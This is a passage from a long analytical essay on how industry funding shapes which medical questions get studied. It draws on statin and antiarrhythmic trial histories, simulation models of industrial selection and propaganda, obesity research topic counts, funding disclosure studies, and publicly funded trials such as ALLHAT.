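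By contrast, the features of trial design she could measure explained about 4% of the effect. These included trial length, number of patients, dose, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. The interval around the 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so the estimate is weak evidence that design doesn't matter.

The 4% may not be the total contribution of design, for two further reasons. First, her method holds the pair of drugs constant, which removes the effect of the choice of comparator. When she looked at that choice separately, she found that companies tested more effective drugs than other funders did and tested them against worse competitors. Both practices would add to the Cochrane review's 1.27 but cannot affect her 0.17. Second, she measured dose by the starting dose, while critics of the antipsychotic trials complained mostly about the maximum dose and how quickly doctors reached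 it.

Publication bias is separate from agenda-shaping because it arises when research is reported. Since 2005 many leading journals have tried to limit it by refusing to publish trials that were not registered in advance. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 among trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 among later ones. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other rules and habits changed in the same years, including a 2007 US law that requires companies to report results. Sismondo told CMAJ in 2013 that the bias looked the same as it had a decade before. Both could be right, because the Cochrane figure includes the choice of comparator, and registration doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy comparison.

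### Why the gap disappeared for statins

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are the best-known exception. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, warned that financial conflicts of interest might have influenced the head-to-head trials that doctors use to choose between statins. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, then examined whether industry-sponsored trials had exaggerated how well the drugs worked.

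Naci and colleagues collected 183 trials, 146 of them sponsored by industry, and used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons of two drugs with indirect ones. If one trial tests statin X against placebo and another tests statin Y against placebo, the two can be combined to compare X with Y indirectly. They treated different doses of a drug as different treatments, so that a statin would not look like a better drug only because it was given at a strong dose. They measured the change in LDL, or "bad", cholesterol.

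Company trials and other trials gave similar results for the same drug at the same dose, differing by an average of 1.8 mg/dL, with an interval from about 11 in one direction to 8 in the other. The two groups also used placebos about equally often (in 44% and 43% of trials), and industry had run 31 of the 35 comparisons that the independent trials covered. Naci and colleagues acknowledge that their test had little power to detect a bias, as the wide interval shows, and they rely more on how closely the two sets of estimates match.

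This undermines the claim that companies reported false effects for statins, but sponsors could still have influenced the evidence. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, had funded all the direct comparisons between its drug and Pfizer's older atorvastatin. Pfizer had funded most of the trials of atorvastatin against still older statins. If each company mainly picks rivals it expects to beat, its drug will usually win, even if every trial is accurate and agrees with independent trials of the same drugs and doses.

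Naci and colleagues accept that testing products against weaker alternatives may skew the available evidence, but they object to calling this bias, a word they keep for wrong estimates of a drug's effect. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* similarly argues, from Cochrane's own definition, that industry influence is not a distinct form of bias. The distinction is fair and useful, since a false result needs a different remedy from a true result about a badly chosen comparison. But a doctor who judges drugs by how many trials they won will be misled either way. The accurate trials give an accurate picture only after someone combines them in a network meta-analysis, and Naci and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis that ignored dose would produce biased results.

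Statins were also unusually easy to compare fairly. Researchers knew well how a statin's effect rises with its dose, so a company could not easily have underdosed a rival's drug without anyone noticing. Manufacturers had run many trials against each other's statins. The outcome was measured by a blood test, not by a clinician's rating of the patient as in psychiatric trials. The antidepressants Oostrom studied had less of each advantage, which may be why she found a sponsorship effect and Naci and colleagues did not.

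The reassurance also applies only to cholesterol, a surrogate outcome for which independent trials could confirm the industry's figures. Naci and colleagues could not repeat their analysis for deaths, the outcome that patients care about most, because industry had funded almost all of the trials that measured them. Few trials were designed to compare deaths between two statins.

### Trials that companies have no reason to run

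Bero pointed out to the National Academies workshop that sponsored and independent trials can't be compared when a drug's maker has sponsored every study of it, as is common for new drugs. Industry money is also common in the studies that doctors are most likely to hear about. Of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding and 47% had industry staff involved in the analysis, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

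Makers also lose interest in a drug as it gets older. Oostrom found that they were involved in about half of the tests of their drugs in the two decades after approval, but in almost none after 30 years. By then other firms can usually sell cheap copies, so the original maker would be paying for research that mostly benefited its competitors. Old drugs still appear in trials, often as comparators in trials run by others. Perphenazine, for example, did well in the publicly funded CATIE trial.

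Companies sometimes study treatments that nobody owns, if those treatments compete with their own products. In 1996 an independent meta-analysis found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even keen supporters of the herb did not claim it helped such people. If the critics were right, both results could be true. Pfizer's trial would have answered a legitimate question, but people with mild depression would have learned very little from it.

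Long-term harms are another gap in the evidence. The average trial in Oostrom's collection lasted nine weeks, while many people take antidepressants for years. A short trial can detect nausea but has little chance of detecting a problem that takes five years to develop. Longer trials cost more, and a company that has already won approval has little to gain from looking for such a problem, so it may prefer to confirm a known advantage. After the painkiller Vioxx was approved, Merck ran a trial to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. Merck's chief scientist described trials of this kind as "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

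The gap is easiest to measure for diseases of poor countries. Flacco and colleagues sorted their head-to-head trials by funder and by subject.

| Subject of the trial | Industry (182 trials) | Nonprofit funders only (87 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disorders | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| Diabetes | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| Infectious diseases | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Antiparasitic drugs | 1.6% | 8.0% |

The percentages correspond to 16 industry trials of diabetes drugs and 3 of antiparasitic drugs. In recent years diabetes has directly killed roughly 1.6 million people a year, and malaria, which is only one of the parasitic diseases, about 600,000. Diabetes causes two to three times as many deaths as malaria, but companies ran about five times as many head-to-head trials of diabetes drugs as of all antiparasitic drugs together. Death counts also understate the burden of malaria, because most of the people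 it kills are young children.

Three trials are too few for a precise ratio, and the figures cover only one year and one type of trial. Flacco and colleagues also did not set out to measure disease burden. But we would expect this direction, since most people with malaria cannot pay much for a drug. Nonprofit funders ran seven antiparasitic trials, more than twice as many as industry, although they ran fewer than half as many trials overall.

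## Can the choice of studies mislead scientists who are all honest?

Comparisons of real trials can't fully separate the effect of a sponsor's choice of studies from the effects of its other advantages, such as having a better drug or leaving failed trials unpublished. Some philosophers of science have therefore simulated scientific communities on a computer. They can make every simulated scientist honest, add a sponsor, and see whether the community still reaches the wrong answer.

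### The basic model

The economists Bala and Goyal devised the underlying model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a version in which scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. Treatment A is well understood and works half of the time. Treatment B is new and works slightly better, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.

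Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it on some patients. Those who favour A keep using A, so they get no evidence about B from their own patients. All the scientists then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 40% chance that B is better, and a colleague reports that B worked for seven patients out of ten. That result is 2.2 times as likely if B's true success rate is 55% as if it is 45%, so her belief rises to about 60% and she tries B in the next round.

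Such communities tend towards agreement. How likely they are to agree on the truth depends on the size of the studies, how much the treatments differ and who sees whose results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) sets out the same framework. Communities can reach the wrong answer even without interference. If early tests of B happen to give poor results, everyone's belief that B is better may fall below 50%, and then nobody tests B again. Zollman found that communities in which everybody sees everybody's results can be more prone to this, because a run of misleading results reaches all of them at once.

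### A sponsor that chooses the scientists

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) makes three changes to Zollman's model. Scientists differ in productivity, each starting with between 50 and 100 trials per round. They also differ in method, so two honest scientists can test the same drug and get different success rates because they count different things as a success. Scientists occasionally leave the field, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already in it, with the chance of copying a particular scientist equal to that scientist's share of all trials.

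In their main simulations, the drug is worse than no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without it and 45% with it, but each scientist's method shifts these figures up or down by a random amount. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for extra trials and doesn't change the scientist's beliefs or methods.

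Even small amounts of funding made a community of 20 scientists noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made this even less likely. The funded scientists produced more of the evidence that their colleagues saw and trained more of the newcomers. If half of the scientists are funded and each funded scientist gets 20 extra trials a round, a newcomer has a 56% chance of copying a funded scientist. With 100 extra trials, the chance is 70%.

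The company needs scientists whose methods differ. If differences in method shift the drug's success rate with a standard deviation of one point, about one scientist in 740 will clear the three-point threshold, and the company will probably find nobody to fund. If the standard deviation is five points, 27% will clear it. But differences in method also made the simulated community less reliable when there was no company, since a misleading method can spread by luck, so some of the wrong answers in the funded simulations would have happened anyway.

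In a hypothetical example, ten labs study a drug for a condition from which 50% of patients recover without treatment. Five use a method that estimates recovery on the drug at 55%, and the other five use one that estimates it at 45%. A sponsor funds the first five. The number of sponsored labs doubles each round as their trainees set up their own labs.

| Round | Favoured labs | Other labs | Favoured share | Average recovery rate reported |
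|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 89% | 53.9% |

The average lab reports a benefit from the first round on, although no lab has changed its method. Adding up all the results gives the wrong answer, unlike with the invented disease in the first section, and the reader has to notice that the labs are measuring different things. The doubling is much faster than anything in Holman and Bruner's simulations, where the community stays at 20 people and one person leaves about every 50 rounds.

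### The heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner based their model on a real disaster. People who have had a heart attack often develop an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, and many of those who die soon afterwards have had one. In the 1970s it seemed obvious that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the treatment by how many patients died.

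Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias, a surrogate for survival. Such studies took days or weeks, while studies of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies naturally went to researchers like these two. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs, they chose Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths would be "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none were on the programme.

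During the early 1980s, suppression of arrhythmias became the default measure for antiarrhythmic drugs, even among researchers without company money. Winkle then found signs of deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views. Holman and Bruner argue that selecting researchers in this way, without changing their views, did more damage than any conflict of interest.

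The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government supported, finally measured deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had arrhythmias that were mild or that they did not notice. The researchers first tried the drugs on all of them. Only the 1,727 patients (75%) whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed went on to the randomised comparison with placebo, so the surrogate had improved in everyone compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991).

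Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that such drugs caused tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of deaths. The preliminary figures showed about 46 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, so 50,000 deaths would require roughly a million patients like those in the trial. Not every user was like them, so the estimate depends heavily on who was taking the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying results from a narrow group of heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

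*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that philosophers have usually told the CAST story as a lesson in trusting statistical evidence over plausible theories. Both readings can be right, because the theory was plausible and companies had a reason to promote it. The theory's popularity also has a less sinister explanation. John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, recalls in the James Lind Library that he and his colleagues tested a similar drug, lorcainide, around 1980. They looked at arrhythmias because that was the fashion. The drug suppressed them, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, against one of 47 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only one or two trials in a hundred, but the researchers had not planned to compare deaths and put the gap down to chance.

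*The Lancet* and several cardiology journals rejected their paper, which did not appear until 1993. By then the manufacturer had dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial. Hampton blames fashion, small trials and journals' lack of interest. If he is right, the surrogate could have become popular without industry money, although company funding would still have helped it spread.

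### A propagandist who chooses the results

Weatherall and colleagues model a different kind of influence. They add policymakers, who do no experiments, listen to some of the scientists, and start out doubting that B is better. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes on to the policymakers only those that favour A. Every result is genuine, and the scientists never hear from the propagandist. As an example of such propaganda, in 1954 the tobacco industry's council sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

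In many of the simulations the scientists correctly agreed that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. To see why, suppose that 20 scientists each try B on ten patients, and that B works 55% of the time. On average, a study then has one more success than failure. But by chance about 26% of the studies, or five of the 20, will have more failures than successes, by an average of three. A policymaker who hears directly from ten scientists learns of about ten more successes than failures. The propagandist then tells her about the five unfavourable studies, which together have about 16 more failures than successes, and she moves towards the wrong answer. On average she would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the right one.

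Larger studies make the propagandist's job much harder. The table applies the same rules to studies of different sizes.

| Patients in each study | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Misleading studies out of 20 | Scientists a policymaker must hear from to move towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.01 | 1 |

A misleading study of 100 patients can be more persuasive than a misleading study of ten, but large studies mislead less often, and the honest studies are far more informative. It is therefore better to spend a fixed budget on a few large studies. Weatherall and colleagues compared ten scientists with ten patients each to two scientists with 50 each, and the policymakers did better with two. The propagandist also does worse when the gap between the treatments is larger. If B worked 70% of the time, only about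 5% of the ten-patient studies would point the wrong way.

More scientists can make matters worse. Suppose a policymaker has time to listen to ten scientists, who report ten net successes. In a community of ten, the propagandist can find only about eight net failures to show her, so she will tend towards the truth. In a community of 50, the propagandist can find about 40, which outweigh the same ten successes. A long scientific debate also helps a propagandist who is already winning, because each round brings new misleading results. This complicates Zollman's finding that scientists often do better when they take their time to agree.

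A propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the convenient ones. The best strategy for the propagandist is then always to make each study as small as possible. With money for 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which B failed. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B. Additional independent scientists help policymakers in this case, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. Passing on other people's results is often more effective than paying for new studies, and it costs less and is harder to detect.

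Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a reporter who passes on one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results in favour of B were stronger on average, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random.

### Two kinds of choice

The company in Holman and Bruner's model can mislead the scientists themselves by choosing whom to fund. The propagandist chooses which results policymakers hear about, so policymakers can be wrong even when the scientists are all right. A policymaker could correct for this by reading every study, or a good meta-analysis of them. This would not be enough against the company, because its funding has already influenced which studies exist. For the heart-rhythm drugs, a perfect meta-analysis of effects on arrhythmias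 would have confirmed that the drugs suppressed them. Finding out whether the drugs saved lives required a trial that counted deaths.

A company can both fund scientists whose methods suit it and pass on the results it finds convenient. Funding those scientists first gives it more such results to pass on later.

Neither simulation covers the simplest kind of agenda-shaping, in which a sponsor pays for sound work on a different question, because all the simulated scientists study the same two options. Weatherall and colleagues give a real example from the council, which supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This true and important finding helped cigarette companies by giving them another cause of lung cancer to talk about. In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) use models of cause and effect to analyse cases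 like this, and argue that accurate, high-quality research can mislead even rational learners by changing their beliefs about what causes what.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows exactly how far each scientist's method favours its drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that nobody could know this in real life, since even the scientists don't. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from each scientist's results. It still moved the community to the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods were more varied. The objection is also less serious in the heart-rhythm case, where companies could read in the journals which scientists measured arrhythmias and which counted deaths.

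Public money doesn't necessarily help. Holman and Bruner added to their model an agency that gave grants to any scientist who ran more than 75 trials per round. Scientists start with between 50 and 100 trials, so half qualify unaided. A scientist with 20 extra trials from the company needs only 55 of his own, so 90% of these scientists qualify. The agency therefore favors scientists the company already funds, and the community does worse than if the agency ignored company-funded work. Many researchers whom companies paid to study heart-rhythm drugs also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, as did many of the tobacco council's grantees.

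Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could reliably tell which work to ignore, because scientists often fail to disclose company funding. In their model, a funder that gave out money at random seemed to counteract the company's influence. Random funding may have a drawback, because arrangements that maintain a variety of approaches can also stop scientists from quickly adopting one that works, as Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

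Regulation might narrow the company's options. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that the rules for getting a drug onto the market limit this kind of influence by reducing the variety of methods, though he accepts that the available evidence can't settle every step of his argument. But a common standard can also require a bad measure. If the FDA had required the measure that Morganroth's conference recommended, the rule would have spread the mistake faster than any grant programme could.

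The propagandist's success depends on naive policymakers, who treat the results they are sent as a fair sample and count a study twice if they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without the double counting and report similar but weaker effects. In the example of 20 scientists with ten patients each, removing the double counting means the policymaker would need to hear from nine scientists instead of 16.

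It would help her even more to know how the propagandist selects studies. If B were the worse treatment, about ten of the 20 studies would point against it, and the propagandist would pass on all ten. A policymaker who knows that there were 20 studies and receives only five should therefore conclude that B is probably better. So the paper's abstract is misleading when it calls the simulated policymakers rational without qualification. They apply Bayes' rule correctly, but to a false assumption about where their evidence comes from. Real policymakers may well make the same mistake, particularly if they don't know how many studies there are. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying more sceptical policymakers in future work.

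Holman and Bruner's simulated scientists are also too passive because they never change their method. In reality, Winkle changed his when he saw a danger, and several researchers with industry funding later took leading roles in CAST. The simulations are better at explaining how a community comes to rely on a bad measure than how it stops.

### What could historical data confirm?

Holman and Bruner support their model with the histories of a few prominent researchers, chosen because they fit it. A fairer test would start with everyone who published on heart-rhythm drugs in, say, 1978, and record each person's method before any company money arrived. If selection was the main influence, the funded researchers would mostly have kept their methods, published more than similar researchers without funding, and trained students who used the same methods. If the companies mainly steered researchers,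 many would have switched to measuring arrhythmias after getting company money. If Hampton is right about fashion, measuring arrhythmias would have spread about as fast among researchers whom no company had funded or trained as among the rest. These patterns could overlap, since a fashion can start with the most productive labs.

Historians could test the propagandist model by comparing the studies in the council's pamphlets with everything published on smoking by the same date, and then asking whether doctors who read only the pamphlets had different beliefs from those who read the journals. The first comparison is feasible, but the second is difficult because few people in 1954 kept records of what doctors read. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't show what actually happened, but argue that their results and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the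 industry's tactics were an important cause of the long delay in regulating tobacco. The tactics probably contributed, but the delay had other plausible causes, such as the companies' political donations and the popularity of smoking, even among doctors and legislators. The simulations leave these out, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the delay came from the choice of studies.

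## How general is the pattern, and why do the usual checks miss it?

Tobacco, sugar and drug companies left unusually good records of how they influenced research, so they may not be typical. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, looked for evidence from any industry. They searched three databases and found 36 studies of whether company money affects which questions scientists ask, leaving out those that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions.

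Nineteen of the 36 studies compared the topics that different sponsors pay for. Companies tended to favour products, processes and activities they could sell. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the researchers' own press release from the University of Sydney, reports that medical companies mostly fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, so they can advertise a manufactured product containing the nutrient as healthy.

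Seven more studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. They describe more deliberate tactics, such as building up research that would protect a company from lawsuits and spreading the industry's priorities through conferences and committees. The last ten were surveys and interviews with researchers, whose views of industry's role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

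These studies show, unsurprisingly, that companies and other funders study different things, but they are weaker evidence that companies distort a field. The 19 comparisons are snapshots, so they can't show what the scientists would have studied without the money. The documents come from industries that were already under suspicion. The review maps the evidence but does not estimate the size of the influence, and its search ended in September 2017. Bero, one of its four authors, has also done much of the research on this subject, so the reviewers were probably judging some of their own work.

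The 36 studies support the claim that company money favours things a company can sell. Bero made a stronger claim at the National Academies workshop, that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health. But some things companies sell, such as a good blood-pressure drug, are very good for public health.

Researchers in other fields describe a similar preference. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views, quotes one who wrote that industry "fails to address many key research and policy questions". These are opinions from people with a stake in the argument, and the review cautions against treating them as findings.

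### Counting topics in obesity research

Bero's group also counted topics directly. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) sorted 213 randomised trials of diets for obesity by topic and funder. A companion paper by Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) did the same for 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time and record what they eat without changing it.

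| | 213 trials | 121 cohort studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specific nutrients | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Single foods or food groups | 11.3% | about half |
| Whole dietary patterns | 0.9% | 18.2% |

Two-thirds (66.7%) of the trials with food-industry funding manipulated specific nutrients. The abstract also reports that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, such as eating out, against 66.9% of the other trials. Because 33.1% and 66.9% add up to exactly 100%, they may instead be the shares of dietary-behaviour trials with and without industry funding. If so, they mean little unless we know what share of all the trials industry funded.

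The topics of the cohort studies did not differ significantly between funders, but only ten of the studies (8.3%) disclosed food-industry money. About half of all the cohort studies considered highly processed food. The ten would have differed significantly from the rest in the expected direction only if at most one of them had considered it, so this comparison could have missed quite a large difference.

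The type of study seems to matter at least as much as the funder. Researchers can fairly easily run a trial that changes how much fat or protein people eat for a few months, but getting people to follow a whole new diet for years is much harder, a problem cohort studies don't have. Some of the emphasis on single nutrients therefore probably comes from scientists' preference for randomised trials. Trials also paid little attention to how heavily processed the food was, whoever funded them, so industry money can't explain all of that gap.

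The first section reported that 40% of food-industry projects studied physical activity. According to the University of Sydney press release, when the group looked for lists of projects that food companies had funded, only those from Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science had enough detail. The 40% appears to come from this analysis, so it describes two sponsors and not the food industry. Coca-Cola has an obvious reason to blame obesity on lack of exercise rather than sugary drinks, but a bakery might not.

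### What does it cost to move a scientist?

A lopsided agenda could arise because funders steer scientists toward certain topics or because they select scientists already working on them, and topic counts cannot distinguish the two. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how hard it is to steer scientists with public money. It examined invitations from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to apply for funding on particular topics, and how much scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money on offer and on how close the topic was to their earlier work.

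More money attracted only modestly more applicants, and a scientist's similarity to the funding call mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% of scientists by similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an earlier draft, in which Myers estimated how much money it took to move a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a difference he called qualitatively small. A funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year. The published summary calls the amount "substantial" without giving a figure.

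If changing what a researcher studies costs anything like that much, the sugar foundation's $6,500 for the Harvard review, worth about $49,000 in 2016, could not have changed anyone's direction far. Small grants make more sense as a way to select researchers who were already inclined to do the work the funder wanted.

Myers's estimate probably overstates what a company would need to pay to steer researchers. NIH applicants compete and often lose, so part of the money compensates for the risk of rejection, whereas a company can offer a contract. His conclusion also concerns people who have already begun their careers. Doctoral students have no subject to abandon, and a company that pays for a professorship can influence what several years of students learn to work on.

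The pattern can start early in a new industry. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and a month later two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists their topics, which included the medicinal potential of cannabis compounds, the genetics of growing the plant in cold climates, and the role of cannabis in the opioid overdose crisis. The chairs could produce excellent research on all of these topics without studying harms such as dependence, which the list does not mention.

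If it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, a sponsor draws fewer of them away from other questions. In the invented example, most of the 40 teams studying minor causes of the disease would probably have studied them anyway, though with less money, and few would have worked on the main cause. But a public funder who wants scientists to take up a neglected question also has to pay for the switch. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

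### Peer review, replication and quality ratings

All three of these checks begin with a study that someone has already done. A peer reviewer who spots a convenient question can ask the authors to describe their comparator honestly or tone down their conclusion, or she can recommend rejection, but none of these would produce the missing study. Reviewers also seldom act on what they know about funding. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham et al., 2025) reviews 81 papers, including a survey of reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Most of those surveyed expressed concern about conflicts of interest but generally did not report doing anything about them. They may have been right to do nothing, because the source of funding doesn't change whether a manuscript is sound.

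Replication tests the same question as the original study. If scientists replicated all 45 studies of the invented disease, 80 of the 90 studies would be on the minor causes, and the main cause would still have 11% of the research. Replicators sometimes add a second dose or a better outcome measure, which can fill a gap, but then they are asking a new question.

Risk-of-bias tools rate how researchers conducted and reported a trial. Typical items include whether treatments were assigned at random, whether patients knew what they were taking, and whether the report left out any results. A company's trial can do well on all of these, as Cochrane's reviewers found. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that even when a study's methods meet high standards, the sponsor's money may have influenced the results through how the question was framed.

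GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use to rate how much confidence a body of evidence deserves, is a partial exception. Panels mark evidence down if the trials used the wrong comparator or a surrogate outcome. They can spot these problems because they write down their own question before looking at the trials and can compare the two. A panel that wanted to know in 1985 whether heart-rhythm drugs save lives would have noticed that the trials measured only heart rhythm. But it would still have had no answer, and could only have recommended that someone run a trial that measured deaths.

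### Disclosure

Disclosure is different because it concerns funding. Nearly all medical journals now ask authors to declare who paid them. In the surveys that Graham and colleagues collected, the median share of journals with a disclosure policy was 97% for authors but only 32% for editors.

The declarations are often incomplete. When researchers checked them against other records, such as the US government's database of company payments to doctors, the share that matched completely ranged from 1% among authors in eye-disease journals to 94% among speakers at surgical meetings. Some of the highest rates came from samples in which most authors had nothing to declare. In one study of physicians who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices, only 15% consistently named the company in their later papers.

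Better enforcement would solve only part of the problem. A complete disclosure names the company that funded a study, but doesn't list the studies that the company declined to fund. It also covers only direct payments. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, the study of research agendas cited in the first section, criticises earlier work for looking only at direct ties between universities and companies. A scientist who learned to measure heart rhythms in a company-sponsored laboratory, then kept measuring them on a public grant, would have had nothing to declare.

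Even when readers know who funded a study, it isn't clear what they should do. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how doctors use this information. The researchers sent 503 internal medicine specialists summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and 269 replied. Each summary described a trial with one of three levels of rigour, and either named the NIH as the funder, named a drug company, or didn't mention funding. Combining drug, rigour and funding made 27 versions, and each doctor read three.

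The doctors recognised good methods. They also marked down company-funded trials, by about as much when the trials were rigorous as when they were weak, according to MDedge. They were 36% less willing to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one. Company funding reduced their willingness nearly as much, by 32% compared with summaries that did not mention funding. They were about half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

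Darrow (2012) reports in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* that Kesselheim and colleagues thought the doctors' scepticism of company trials was a mistake, because a trial's rigour should be the main reason to believe it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published their study with an editorial, "Believe the data", which also deplored the scepticism. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* defends the doctors. It argues that a reader can't see whether a company held back data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company trials, it is rational to trust those trials less, though nobody knows how much less. The evidence on unpublished antidepressant trials supports this defence.

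Doctors may not behave like this at work. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) acknowledges, and this may have encouraged them to show that they were alert to it. The company version also described the lead author as having financial ties to the company, according to NEJM Clinician, so the experiment can't separate the effect of funding from the effect of those ties. Other experiments found less evidence of an effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found no effect on Dutch psychiatrists' judgements of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. In a simulation with American obstetricians and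 gynaecologists, 69% said that disclosure was important for evaluating results, but the researchers saw no sign that they discounted any of the results.

Discounting company-funded findings would not fill gaps in what has been studied. Suppose a company runs a sound trial that shows its drug is better than a placebo, and nobody has compared the drug with an older, cheaper one. A doctor who discounts the trial still doesn't know how the two drugs compare, and if the finding is right, she is also less sure of something true.

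### Paying for the missing trial

Most proposed remedies don't deal with the choice of questions. Graham and colleagues cite an earlier review that sorted 49 ways of managing corporate influence under four headings: transparency, management, monitoring and education, and prohibition. None of these is about funding the studies that companies leave out. Research on remedies is also thin. Graham and colleagues found that most studies concern disclosure alone, and that the experiments generally showed little effect. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications about hospitals and universities that have conflicts of interest themselves. Almost all made recommendations, but few of the empirical ones went beyond describing cases.

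The most direct remedy is for a public body to run the comparison that companies avoid. The best-known example is ALLHAT, a trial of blood-pressure drugs that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran from 1994 to 2002. Doctors had been switching to expensive new drugs, although cheap diuretics (pills that make the body shed salt and water) had been available for decades. ALLHAT compared one of these diuretics, chlorthalidone, with three newer drugs in more than 42,000 people.

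The researchers stopped giving one of the newer drugs, doxazosin, in 2000 because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic. On the diuretic and the two remaining newer drugs, between 11% and 12% of patients had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease within six years. Heart failure was least common on the diuretic. Critics pointed out that patients taking one of the newer drugs, lisinopril, had slightly higher blood pressure during the trial, which may have made it look worse than it is. But the diuretic had done at least as well as drugs that cost many times more, and no manufacturer had much reason to find this out, although Pfizer, which made two of the newer drugs, paid part of the trial's cost.

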